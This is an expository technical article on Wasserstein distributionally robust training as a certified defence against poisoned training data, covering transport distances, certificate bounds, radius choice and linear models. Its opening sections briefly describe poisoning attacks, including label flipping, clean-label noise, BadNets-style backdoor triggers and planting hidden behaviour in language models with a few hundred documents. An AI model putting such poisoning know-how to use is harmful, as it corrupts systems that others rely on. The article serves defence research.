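# Wasserstein distributionally robust training as a certified defence against poisoned training data

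## Poisoned data, transport distance and what a certificate promises

Data poisoning means changing, relabelling or inserting training examples to alter the model learned from them. Wasserstein distributionally robust training is a proposed defence. Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data, where loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. The robust version picks the model with the lowest worst-case loss, which is the highest average loss the model could have on any data distribution within a set distance of the training data. If the clean distribution lies within that distance, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the model's average loss on clean data, and the trainer can compute it without seeing the clean data. Such a bound is called a certificate, meaning a computable bound that holds for every attack within a stated limit,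 including untried ones.

Poisoning is hard to carry out in practice because it requires some control over the training data, but the US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists three documented cases in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay off Twitter in 2016 after users poisoned it in less than 24 hours of conversation. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. Somebody also submitted near-copies of a piece of ransomware to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to make it misclassify the whole ransomware family. All three attacks relied on the system continuing to learn from new data after release.

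Attackers can similarly poison the training data of models that learn from the open web. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), as few as 250 malicious documents can plant hidden behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, for about 60 US dollars.

### The main attacks

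Describing a poisoning attack requires both the poisoned fraction, β, which is the share of training examples the attacker controls, and how far the attacker moves each of those examples. The well-known attacks combine these two quantities in quite different ways.

Label flipping changes the labels of training examples but not their inputs. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that relabelling a small share of spam messages as legitimate can significantly weaken a spam filter. Spam filters seem to be unusually vulnerable, since NIST says that label flipping may require a large percentage of poisoned examples before a model's overall performance collapses.

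An attacker who inserts new points controls the input as well as the label. In one early attack, researchers wrote spam messages containing long runs of words that normally appear in legitimate mail. A filter trained on these messages blocked more genuine email. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) compared insertion attacks with label flipping against defences that screen the training data for suspicious points. It found that label flipping was fast to run but significantly less effective.

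An attacker can also make very small changes to many examples. One published attack uses a generative model to add noise to a neural network classifier's training examples without changing the labels. The noise degrades the classifier as a whole, and β can be as high as 1. Researchers call this a clean-label attack because the attacker has no control over the labels. The assumption is realistic for malware detection, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus software assigns the label.

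A backdoor changes a model's output only when a trigger is present. In BadNets, which NIST dates to 2017 and calls the first backdoor poisoning attack, the attacker pastes a small patch onto some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigns that class to any image with the patch. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists particular tokens, whole sentences and writing styles as triggers for text.

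These attacks also differ in what the attacker wants. Some are meant to make the model worse on all inputs, and a developer who monitors ordinary accuracy will usually notice. Backdoors and targeted attacks on a few chosen inputs barely change average performance. This difference matters for a defence whose guarantee concerns average loss.

### Couplings and the Wasserstein distance

Measuring how far an attack has moved a dataset requires a distance between distributions. A dataset of n examples is itself a distribution, with probability 1/n on each example. If we picture two distributions, μ and ν, as piles of sand, a coupling π is a plan for reshaping one pile into the other. Formally, π is a joint distribution over pairs (Z, Z′) in which Z on its own follows μ and Z′ on its own follows ν, so it specifies how much mass moves from each origin to each destination. The Wasserstein distance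 between μ and ν is the smallest average of d(Z, Z′) over all couplings, where d(z, z′) measures how far mass moves from z to z′.

The general definition has an exponent p, which is at least 1. For a metric d, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write the p-Wasserstein distance as

$$W_p(\mu,\nu)=\inf_{\pi}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[d(Z,Z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}$$

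With p = 1 this is the plain average distance travelled. A larger p gives long journeys more weight. As p tends to infinity only the longest journey counts, and the limit is

$$W_\infty(\mu,\nu)=\inf_{\pi}\ \operatorname{ess\,sup}_{\pi}\, d(Z,Z')$$

where the essential supremum is the greatest distance that the plan moves any mass, ignoring sets of probability zero. How much mass makes that longest journey is irrelevant.

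In a simple example, the clean dataset is 0, 3 and 6, each with probability 1/3, and the distance between two numbers is their absolute difference. One attacker replaces the 6 with a 9, which gives 0, 3 and 9. Another adds 1 to every number, which gives 1, 4 and 7.

Suppose the clean points are 0, 3 and 6 and the poisoned points are 0, 3 and 9, with equal mass on each point. One transport plan leaves the mass at 0 and 3 in place and moves the mass at 6 to 9, so the average distance moved is (0 + 0 + 3)/3 = 1. Another plan moves the mass at 3 to 9 and the mass at 6 to 3, for an average of (0 + 6 + 3)/3 = 3. No plan has an average below 1, because a third of the mass has to end up at 9 and the nearest clean point is 3 away, so W₁ = 1. The same reasoning gives W₂ = √(9/3) ≈ 1.73 and W∞ = 3.

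For 1, 4 and 7, the best plan moves every point by 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 1 for every exponent. No plan can do better, because each poisoned point is at least 1 away from every clean point.

| Poisoned dataset | W₁ | W₂ | W∞ | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 9 | 1 | 1.73 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 4, 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column measures only the fraction of the data moved, however short each move is. Kuhn and colleagues show that the smallest fraction any transport plan can move is exactly the total variation distance. This is the natural measure for an attacker who can replace a fraction of the data with anything. By total variation, the single replacement is the milder attack and the uniform shift is the largest possible. W∞ reverses that ranking, and W₁ is the same for both. W₁ can also exceed total variation by any amount. If the attacker had written 9,000 instead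 of 9, total variation would still be 1/3, but W₁ would be 2,998.

Training examples have labels, so the transport cost must also specify how much changing a label adds to the distance. This determines whether a dataset with flipped labels can be a finite distance from the original. *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks* (Farokhi, 2020) applies one norm to the input and the label together, so a flip adds a finite amount that depends on how the labels are scaled. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) uses the distance between the inputs if the labels match and an infinite cost if they differ, so a dataset with even one flipped label is infinitely far from the original.

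### The ambiguity set and the training objective

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) turns the distance into a training method. It grew out of two older approaches. Stochastic programming minimizes the expected loss under one assumed distribution, which may be the wrong one. Robust optimization minimizes the loss at the single worst data point in a permitted set, and the result is often too cautious to be useful. DRO keeps the expectation but takes it under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set. In the Wasserstein version the ambiguity set is a ball: all distributions G within a radius ρ of a centre. With the training data, written D̂ₙ, as the centre, the objective is

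$$\min_{\theta}\ \ \sup_{G:\ W_p(G,\hat D_n)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\ell(\theta;Z)\big]$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ for the loss. One can read this as a game. The trainer chooses θ, and an imaginary opponent then rearranges the training data, within a transport budget of ρ, so as to make that model's average loss as high as possible. At ρ = 0 the opponent can do nothing and the problem is ordinary training. A larger radius covers more attacks, at the price of a higher worst-case loss.

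In the example, a W₁ ball of radius 1 around either poisoned dataset contains the clean one, but a W∞ ball of radius 1 contains it only if the ball is centred on the poisoned dataset 1, 4, 7. The defender therefore makes assumptions about the attacker when choosing the exponent and the transport cost, as well as the radius.

### Before training or after it

The same ball can guard against two different events, and it is easy to confuse them. Li and colleagues set out the order in which things happen. With the training step written in, it runs:

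clean distribution → contamination → sampling → training → deployment

An attacker contaminates a clean distribution P, and the trainer draws a finite sample from the contaminated distribution, fits a model to the sample and deploys it. Farokhi describes the contaminated distribution as a mixture, D = (1 − β)P + βQ, in which each training example comes from P with probability 1 − β and from the attacker's distribution Q with probability β. The strong contamination model, which Li and colleagues adopt, allows a more powerful attacker, who inspects the clean examples before replacing a fraction of them with arbitrary points. Sampling then comes before contamination, but both still precede training.

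Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish three reasons a model can perform poorly, namely overfitting to a small sample, a shift between the data-generating distribution and the conditions of use, and contamination of the training data. Contamination happens before training starts, while overfitting and shift cause harm once the model is in use.

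In the more common use of DRO, the ball is centred on clean data and covers a shift after training, so the worst-case loss over the ball bounds the loss on a future distribution. For example, a hospital might train on its own uncorrupted records and want a model that still works on next year's patients. For poisoning, the ball is centred on the poisoned data and must contain the clean distribution that the attacker disturbed. The Wasserstein distance is symmetric, so if the attacker moved the data by at most ρ, the clean distribution lies within ρ of the poisoned one, and its loss cannot exceed the worst loss in the ball. Both uses solve the same optimization problem, but they make different assumptions about the training data, so the bound applies to a different distribution in each case.

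Farokhi places a Wasserstein ball around the poisoned data and assumes nothing about the attacker's motives, only a limit on how much damage the attacker can do to the training set. This choice is contentious because Blanchet and colleagues assign contamination before training to robust statistics, which optimizes over the most favourable candidate distribution instead of the worst. A defender who fears both poisoning and a later distribution shift can still use a single ball, but by the triangle inequality its radius has to cover the sum of the two distances.

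### Three guarantees under one name

Researchers use the phrase "certified defence" for guarantees that are not interchangeable.

Wasserstein DRO offers a bound on clean risk, the model's expected loss on the uncontaminated distribution. For a trained model θ̂ it takes the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\hat\theta;Z)\big]\le B$$

with B a number that the trainer can compute, given an assumed radius. An earlier method, in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), has a similar aim by a different route. It gives an approximate upper bound on the test loss that any attack could cause by adding a set number of points, provided that training loss is a fair stand-in for test loss.

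A bound on excess risk concerns the gap between the trained model and the best one available:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\hat\theta;Z)\big]-\min_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\theta;Z)\big]$$

Li and colleagues prove that, for linear predictors with convex losses whose rate of change is bounded, and data with bounded covariance, their algorithm comes within a multiple of √β of the best achievable value of the DRO objective. When there is no shift after training, that objective is the clean risk, so the result is an excess-risk bound. Suppose the best model in the class has a clean risk of 0.40 and the trained model 0.42. An excess-risk bound of 0.05 shows that poisoning has done little damage, but a user who does not know the 0.40 cannot tell whether the model is any good. A clean-risk bound of 0.60 limits how bad the model can be, but does not show whether it is nearly optimal or badly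 damaged.

Much of the recent literature instead certifies that the prediction on a given input will not change. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) computes, for each test input, a number of training examples that an attacker could insert or delete without changing the model's prediction. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) gives a more general definition, in which a prediction is robust if it stays the same under every attack within set limits on the number of corrupted training examples, the changes to each one's features and label, and the change to the test input. In *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024), the limit applies to the total size of the perturbations across the training set, and the prediction stays the same with high probability rather than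 certainty. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the idea to text. One of its certificates gives the minimum number of training points an attacker must corrupt to change any token of the output, and another gives the minimum needed to produce a particular harmful output.

If a model trained on clean data would make a wrong prediction, a certificate that the prediction will not change guarantees only that it will stay wrong. As Levine and Feizi point out, a bound on average loss does not protect any particular input. A guarantee of at most 1% errors still allows an error on the very input the attacker cared about.

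The share of inputs with a certificate can also understate the accuracy guaranteed under attack. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives the example of a test set of two inputs and an attacker who can flip the prediction on either one but not both. Neither prediction can be certified, so the share with a certificate is 0%, but no attack can bring the accuracy below 50%.

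## How a ball around poisoned data bounds the loss on clean data

The certificate that Farokhi proposed for poisoned training sets depends on a single condition: the clean distribution P must lie within ρ of the poisoned training set D̂ₙ. P is then among the distributions open to the imaginary opponent, so the loss on P cannot exceed the worst-case loss:

$$W(P,\hat D_n)\le\rho\ \ \Longrightarrow\ \ \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\theta;Z)\big]\ \le\ \sup_{G:\ W(G,\hat D_n)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{G}\big[\ell(\theta;Z)\big]\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

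The inequality needs to hold for every θ because the attacker has influenced θ. Whether P lies in the ball depends only on the data, so if it does, the inequality holds for all parameter vectors at once, including one that the attacker steered the learner towards. It also holds regardless of the model's complexity. Kuhn and colleagues give the general version, in which the probability that the bound holds for all models simultaneously is at least the probability that the ball contains the clean distribution. A network that overfits or is stuck in a poor local minimum still has a valid bound, though it may be high.

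In the earlier example, an attacker changed the dataset 0, 3 and 6 to 0, 3 and 9. Suppose the model predicts a single number θ for every point, and the loss is the absolute error. The W₁ distance between the two datasets is 1, so a ball of radius ρ = 1 around the poisoned data contains the clean data. Absolute error changes by at most 1 when a point moves by 1, so the most the opponent can raise the average loss is 1. At θ = 3, the average loss on the poisoned data is 3, the certificate is 4 and the clean loss is 2. If the attacker gets the learner to choose θ = 9 instead, the poisoned loss is 5 and the certificate and clean loss are both 6, so the bound still holds for this worse model, with equality.

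The trainer has to compute the inner maximum correctly. An algorithm that finds a bad distribution but not the worst one may return a value below the clean loss, so that value is not a certificate. Stopping the outer minimization early is less harmful because it only makes the bound higher than necessary.

### Farokhi's lemma on the radius

It remains to show that P lies in the ball. Farokhi's Lemma 1 does this for the mixture model, D = (1 − β)P + βQ. Writing η for the probability of failure, the lemma is

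$$\Pr\Big[\,W_1(\hat D_n,P)\ \le\ \zeta_n(\eta)+\beta\,W_1(Q,P)\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\eta$$

The radius is a sampling error, ζₙ(η), plus β times the distance between the poison and the clean data.

The proof goes from the training set to D and from D to P. The training set is a random sample from D, and a theorem by the probabilists Fournier and Guillin limits how far such a sample strays from its source. With probability at least 1 − η, W₁(D̂ₙ, D) is at most ζₙ(η), which for large enough n is

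$$\zeta_n(\eta)=\Big(\frac{\log(c_1/\eta)}{c_2\,n}\Big)^{1/\max(d,2)}$$

where d is the number of coordinates in an example, label included, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. (The formula leaves out d = 2, which needs separate treatment.)

We can turn D into P by leaving the share (1 − β)P in place, since it is already distributed as P, and moving the share βQ along an optimal transport plan from Q to P. The average distance moved, over all of D, is βW₁(Q, P), so W₁(D, P) is at most βW₁(Q, P). By the triangle inequality, W₁(D̂ₙ, P) is at most W₁(D̂ₙ, D) + W₁(D, P), which proves the lemma.

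W₁ also equals the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, among all functions that change by no more than 1 per unit of distance (those with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1). For any such function, the difference between its averages under D and P is exactly β times the difference between its averages under Q and P, so W₁(D, P) = βW₁(Q, P).

Farokhi's Theorem 1 sets ρ equal to the radius in the lemma. Then, with probability at least 1 − η, the trained model's clean risk is at least the lowest clean risk any model could reach and at most the optimal value of the robust training problem. The lower bound holds by definition, so the upper bound is the certificate.

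The paper uses β for both the poisoned fraction and the probability of failure. Theorem 1 sets the radius to ρ = ζ(β) + βW(Q, P), and its conclusion holds with probability 1 − β. Taken literally, the theorem gives a dataset with 10% poison a guarantee with 90% confidence, and it requires an infinite radius for a clean dataset because ζ(0) is infinite. The proof doesn't require the poisoned fraction and the failure probability to be equal, and Lemma 1 uses a separate letter for the failure probability.

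The more serious restriction is on the attacker. Every example is drawn independently from D, so the attacker must fix the poison distribution Q before seeing any clean examples. The number of poisoned examples is also random. With β at 1% and 10,000 examples, it is about 100, give or take 10. Farokhi also assumes that D has light tails, meaning that very large values are extremely rare. Because D includes Q, this is partly an assumption about the attacker. Any attack confined to a bounded region satisfies it, but Kuhn and colleagues note that the constants depend on a bound on the tails. An attacker who places points further out can therefore increase both the sampling term and the distance W₁(Q, P).

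### An attacker who has seen the sample

A real attacker may well know the clean data, or most of it. The same argument covers this case if it goes through the clean sample instead of D. Let P̂ₙ be the n clean examples before the attacker edited them. Then

$$W_p(\hat D_n,P)\ \le\ \underbrace{W_p(\hat D_n,\hat P_n)}_{\text{price of the attack}}\ +\ \underbrace{W_p(\hat P_n,P)}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

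The sampling error now concerns only clean examples, so the attacker cannot influence it and only P needs light tails. The attack's contribution to the bound is deterministic, so if the clean sample is close enough to P, the bound holds against every edit within the budget, whatever the attacker knew. Farokhi's version holds with probability 1 − η for one fixed Q at a time, which is weaker than the definition of a certificate requires.

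A defender can also leave sampling error out of ρ and accept a weaker guarantee. If ρ is at least the Wasserstein distance between the clean and poisoned training sets, the worst-case loss bounds the model's average loss on the clean set. This bound holds with certainty and needs no assumption about where the examples came from. However, it does not cover new data, on which a large network can do badly even when its training loss is almost zero.

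### What each attack costs

Suppose an attacker changes a fraction β of the examples and moves none of them further than Δ. The plan that leaves the other examples in place and moves each poisoned one back to its origin has an average p-th power cost of at most βΔᵖ. Hence

$$W_1\le\beta\Delta,\qquad W_p\le\beta^{1/p}\Delta,\qquad W_\infty\le\Delta$$

The same upper bound applies to inserting new examples, by the mixture argument above, with Δ as the greatest distance between an inserted example and a clean one. The actual Wasserstein distance may be smaller than these bounds, since another transport plan may move the data over shorter distances.

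A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so two such images are at most √3,072 ≈ 55.4 apart. Suppose the distance between two examples is the distance between their images, plus κ = 10 if their labels differ. Two examples are then at most 65.4 apart.

| Attack | β | Δ | W₁ at most | W₂ at most | W∞ at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alter every image slightly, keep the labels | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
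| Flip labels | 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Paste a 3-by-3 patch and relabel | 1% | 15.2 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 15.2 |
| Replace image and label with anything | 1% | 65.4 | 0.65 | 6.5 | 65.4 |
| Replace image and label with anything | 0.01% | 65.4 | 0.0065 | 0.65 | 65.4 |
| Replace with anything, inputs unbounded | 1% | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

A change of 0.5 spread evenly over an image alters each number by about 0.009, which is too small to see. Making this change to every image moves the dataset almost as far in W₁ as replacing 1% of the images. In W∞, it moves the dataset by far the least of any attack in the table, while replacing a single image can move it by up to 65.4.

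The exponent that gives the tightest bound depends on the attack. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, note that W_p never falls as p rises, so at a fixed radius a higher exponent gives a smaller ball. If the attacker makes small changes to every example, the required radius is the same for all exponents, and W∞ gives the tightest bound. If the attacker instead replaces a small fraction β of the examples with arbitrary ones, W₁ does. When no two examples are more than Δ apart, W₂² is at most Δ times W₁, so the W₁ ball of radius βΔ lies inside the W₂ ball of radius √β·Δ. Both balls cover the attack, so the W₁ ball gives the tighter bound.

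#### The charge for a label

κ is the distance counted for flipping one label, so it sets how much image movement is equivalent to a flip. With κ = 10, a W₁ radius of 0.1 covers flips of 1% of the labels, but it also lets the opponent move every image by 0.1 instead. With κ = 100, covering the same flips takes a radius of 1, which lets the opponent move every image by 1. A defender concerned only with flipped labels should therefore choose a small κ. But a small κ works badly if the radius also has to cover changes to the images. With κ = 1 and a radius of 0.5, the opponent can flip half the labels, and hardly any classifier will have a useful bound.

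Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, also add a penalty κ for changing a label and let the user choose its size. Li and colleagues set this penalty to infinity, so an attack that changes the number of examples in any class puts the clean data outside every ball of finite radius. The distance can stay finite if the label flips leave the class counts unchanged. For example, if an attacker relabels one cat as a dog and one dog as a cat, the transport plan can keep the labels fixed and swap the two images.

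#### Inputs without a limit

If inputs are unbounded, replacing 1% of them can shift the dataset by an arbitrarily large Wasserstein distance, so no finite radius covers the attack. The simplest remedy is to clip every input to a fixed range before training. The certificate then applies to clean data clipped in the same way.

Even when the radius is finite, unbounded inputs can make the certificate useless. Li and colleagues construct a sequence of distributions, all inside one ball, by moving less and less mass further and further away. A mass of about (ρ/R)ᵖ can move a distance R without leaving the ball, and the average loss along their sequence grows without limit. With a W₁ radius of 0.1, the opponent can move one example in 10,000 a distance of 1,000. If the loss grows like the square of the distance, that adds about 100 to the average, and at a distance of a million it adds about 100,000.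 The worst-case loss is infinite, so the bound is true but does not limit the clean loss. Gao (2020) rules this out in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* by requiring the loss to grow no faster than the p-th power of the distance.

### Why the sampling error shrinks so slowly

The sampling error in Farokhi's lemma falls at the rate n^(−1/d) when d is above 2. If n points are scattered through a d-dimensional cube, the typical gap between neighbours is about n^(−1/d), and the mass of a clean distribution that fills the cube has to move roughly that far to reach the nearest sample. Kuhn and colleagues point out that halving the radius takes 2ᵈ times as much data and that the rate is essentially the best possible.

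One dataset in Farokhi's experiments contains 11 measurements and a quality score for each of 1,599 red wines, so d = 12. Half of the wines are used for training. Halving the sampling error would take 4,096 times as many training wines, or more than three million. For the images above, the required factor is 2 to the power of 3,072, which has 925 digits. Going from a thousand images to a million would reduce n^(−1/d) only from 0.998 to 0.996.

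A radius that includes this term is therefore nearly constant in n, and in high dimensions it can be much larger than the Wasserstein distance the attack moves the data. The radius is this large because the ball is required to contain P. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), containment is sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary, and the smallest radius that preserves the guarantee often shrinks much faster as n grows.

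We can see why from the other description of W₁. When the W₁ distance between the sample and P is small, the sample average is close to the average under P for all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 at the same time, including irregular ones that no model would produce. The certificate requires the averages to be close only for the losses of the models under consideration. The sample average of any one such loss converges at the rate n^(−1/2), whatever the dimension.

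### Guarantees that do without containment

Gao gave the first finite-sample guarantee of this kind for general losses. For Wasserstein exponents p between 1 and 2 and a radius of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, the clean risk of every model in the class is at most the worst-case loss plus a remainder of order 1/n. The clean distribution P must satisfy a transport inequality, which requires any distribution far from P in Wasserstein distance to also be far from it in relative entropy. Every distribution on a bounded region satisfies this when p = 1. In the simplest version of the result, the radius also depends on the logarithm of a covering number, the number of small balls needed to cover the set of possible parameters. For a smooth family, this makes the radius grow with the square root of the number of parameters, though Gao obtains better rates for several models.

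Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, removed the remainder term. Their bound is exact for W₂ on a bounded region when the loss is twice differentiable, so it covers networks with smooth activations such as tanh. Le and Malick extended it to continuous losses, including those of networks with ReLU activations and max-pooling, and to almost any continuous transport cost.

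| Result | Sampling part of the radius | Remainder | Losses covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment (Farokhi; Kuhn and colleagues) | n^(−1/d) for d > 2 | none | any |
| Gao | n^(−1/2), up to logarithms | about 1/n | Lipschitz (p = 1) or with Lipschitz gradient (p = 2) |
| Azizian and colleagues | n^(−1/2) | none | twice differentiable |
| Le and Malick | n^(−1/2), in units of transport cost | none | continuous, bounded class |

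Le and Malick measure the radius in units of transport cost, without taking the root. If the cost is the squared distance, a radius of order n^(−1/2) in their units is a W₂ radius of order n^(−1/4).

All three results assume clean training data, or at most a shift after training, and do not address poisoning, but they extend to it easily. Let w be the Wasserstein distance between the clean sample and the poisoned data, and let r be the radius that one of these theorems requires for the clean sample. By the triangle inequality, the ball of radius w + r around the poisoned data contains the ball of radius r around the clean sample. The worst-case loss over the larger ball is therefore at least as high as the worst-case loss over the smaller one, which is already an upper bound on the clean risk (plus the remainder, in Gao's case). So ρ = w + r is enough, with r of order n^(−1/2) for W₁. The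 theorems hold for all models at once, which is necessary because the model is chosen using the attacker's data.

Azizian and colleagues' theorem applies directly to an attacker who fixes Q in advance. Their bound covers every distribution whose squared W₂ distance from the sampled one is at most ρ(ρ − ρₙ), where ρₙ is of order n^(−1/2). They intended it for a shift after training, but we can also take D as the sampled distribution and P as the shifted one. If W₂(D, P) = w, then ρ = w + ρₙ satisfies the condition, as long as ρ is below roughly half of a critical radius.

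*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) observes that most existing bounds require the radius to vanish as n grows. Those bounds don't suit poisoning, because an attacker who controls 1% of the data can shift the distribution by the same distance w whether there are a thousand examples or a billion. The argument here also avoids this problem, because its radius is w + r and only r has to shrink as n grows.

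#### What the faster rate costs

Containment holds for any model, but the faster guarantees hold only for a limited class of models, so training has to keep the parameters within fixed limits, and the required radius grows with the size of the class. In Le and Malick's theorem, the radius must exceed α/√n, where α includes a factor of 48 and a measure of the richness of the class that grows with the square root of the number of parameters. A network with ten million parameters and 50,000 training images has 200 parameters per image, which contributes a factor of √200, or about 14, before the factor of 48 and the other constants. Such a radius is useless when the largest possible distance is 65.4. The n^(−1/2) rate removes the dependence on the dimension of the data, but it does not give a usable radius for a network with many more parameters than examples.

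*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) replaces the parameter count with the covering number of the sample space. This number grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, which brings back the original difficulty. The paper responds that the intrinsic dimension of real data is often much lower than the number of coordinates. That is plausible for photographs, but an attacker's examples need not have this property. This does not affect the nested-ball argument, because its sampling term concerns only the clean examples.

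Useful radii also have an upper limit. Azizian and colleagues define a critical radius, and Le and Malick use a version of it for general transport costs. Each model has an average cost, over the clean distribution, of moving an example to the nearest point where that model's loss is greatest. The critical radius is the lowest such average over all models in the class. Once ρ reaches a particular model's average, the opponent can move every example to a point where that model's loss is greatest. The worst-case loss around P is then the highest loss possible, which adds nothing to the bound that a defender with a bounded loss knew before training.

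### Where the radius could come from

Theorem 1 gives ρ in terms of W₁(Q, P), but the defender knows neither Q nor P. The defender cannot determine this distance from the poisoned dataset, because the same dataset could result from a large attack or from none. Training also does not reveal when the radius is too small, since it runs as usual and returns a number that looks like a certificate.

The usual ways of choosing a radius were not designed for this problem. Gao notes that practitioners mostly use cross-validation, which means training with several radii and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. When the data is poisoned, the held-out part contains poison too, so models that fit the poison score better. Even with clean data, cross-validation selects a radius for its performance rather than for a valid bound. An experiment in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*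 (2026) separately records three radii: the one chosen by cross-validation, the one with the lowest test loss, and the smallest one for which the bound holds in at least 95% of trials. Measuring the last of these requires repeated samples and the true out-of-sample loss, which are available in a simulation but not to a defender.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) considers a radius derived from conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out examples to set error margins. Such a radius can be a sensible starting point, but according to the paper it is not certified in general, because it controls only a single quantile and does not ensure that the clean distribution lies in the ball.

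Another idea is to train a second model to predict the radius from features of the dataset. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that if the predicted radius is at least the true distance to the data-generating distribution with probability 1 − η, the bound holds with at least that probability. The guarantee therefore depends on the predictor, whose reliability has to come from past datasets with known distances, and an attacker can choose an attack that none of them contained.

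*Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) starts from an assumed class of distributions and seeks the smallest radius that covers all of them with a given confidence. It calls this task clear, "at least conceptually", and approximates the answer by drawing samples from candidate distributions and measuring how far each sample lies from the distribution it came from. This seems a reasonable way to estimate the sampling error, provided the class contains P. To estimate the attack's contribution to the radius this way, the defender would also have to list the possible attacks.

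A small set of trusted examples would help, but it would also make the certificate less necessary. The defender could measure the distance from the poisoned data to the trusted set and add the trusted set's own sampling error, but that error shrinks slowly, at the rate n^(−1/d). Testing the finished model on the trusted examples is much easier. With 1,000 examples kept out of training and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the clean risk to within 0.04 of the measured average, with 95% confidence and no assumption about the attack. Wasserstein certificates are therefore most useful to a defender who has no trusted data, or who wants a guarantee before collecting any.

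Such a defender has to set the radius from what is known about how the data arrived. If at most 2% of the images came from sources that an attacker could reach, and the pixel range and label penalty limit Δ to 65.4, then the attack can move the data by at most 1.31 in W₁. Each part of that figure is either a fact about the data format or a checkable claim about the supply chain. Azizian et al. and Le and Malick both end by calling for a better way to select the radius, and for poisoning it is hard to see how one could work without such information.

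A trainer can also compute the worst-case loss for a range of radii and publish the curve, instead of choosing one radius. *A Unified Perspective* lists treating the radius as a design parameter among the options. Suppose the bound stays acceptable up to a W₁ radius of 0.3 and the trainer needs a guarantee only on the clean training set. With the transport costs above, the model then tolerates arbitrary replacement of 0.46% of the examples, flips of 3% of the labels, or a shift of 0.3 in every image. The trainer has to judge from the data's origins whether the actual attack was smaller than that.

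## Linear and logistic models, where the worst case becomes a penalty

For most models, finding the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball is itself a hard optimization problem. Linear models are easier because an example x affects the loss only through its label and one number, the score θ·x, which is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the model's weight for that feature. As a result, for several common losses, the worst-case loss equals the average training loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Statisticians have long used such penalties, called regularizers, to prevent overfitting.

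### From a transport budget to a penalty

Suppose the loss of model θ has Lipschitz constant L(θ), so that moving an example by a distance d raises its loss by at most L(θ)d. Any distribution G in a W₁ ball of radius ρ can be reached from the training data by moving the mass an average distance of at most ρ. The average loss therefore rises by at most ρL(θ):

$$\sup_{G:\ W_1(G,\hat D_n)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_G\big[\ell(\theta;Z)\big]\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta;z_i)+\rho\,L(\theta)$$

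Farokhi proves this bound and minimizes its right-hand side instead of the worst-case loss. If the ball contains the clean data, the right-hand side is a certificate, whatever method produced θ.

The difficulty is usually L(θ). Kuhn and colleagues point out that computing it is NP-hard even for some convex losses, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. For a linear model, L(θ) is at most the steepest slope of the loss, as a function of the score, times the most that the score can change when the input moves by one unit. That second factor is the dual norm of the weights:

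$$\|\theta\|_*=\max\{\theta\cdot x:\ \|x\|\le 1\}$$

The dual norm depends on how the defender measures distance between inputs. With Euclidean distance, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of θ. If the distance is the largest absolute change in any one feature, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which is the penalty used in lasso regression. This penalty suits a defence against an attacker who can alter all the features a little. If the distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the features, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight.

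### When the penalty is exact

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, prove that the bound is an equality for linear models with convex Lipschitz losses if the inputs are unbounded and the labels are fixed. The worst-case loss is then exactly

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta;z_i)+\rho\,s\,\|\theta\|_*$$

where s is the steepest slope of the loss. The slope is 1 for absolute error in regression and for the hinge and logistic losses in classification. The Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to a threshold δ and linear beyond it, has s = δ. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) has the corresponding result for general convex losses on an unbounded space.

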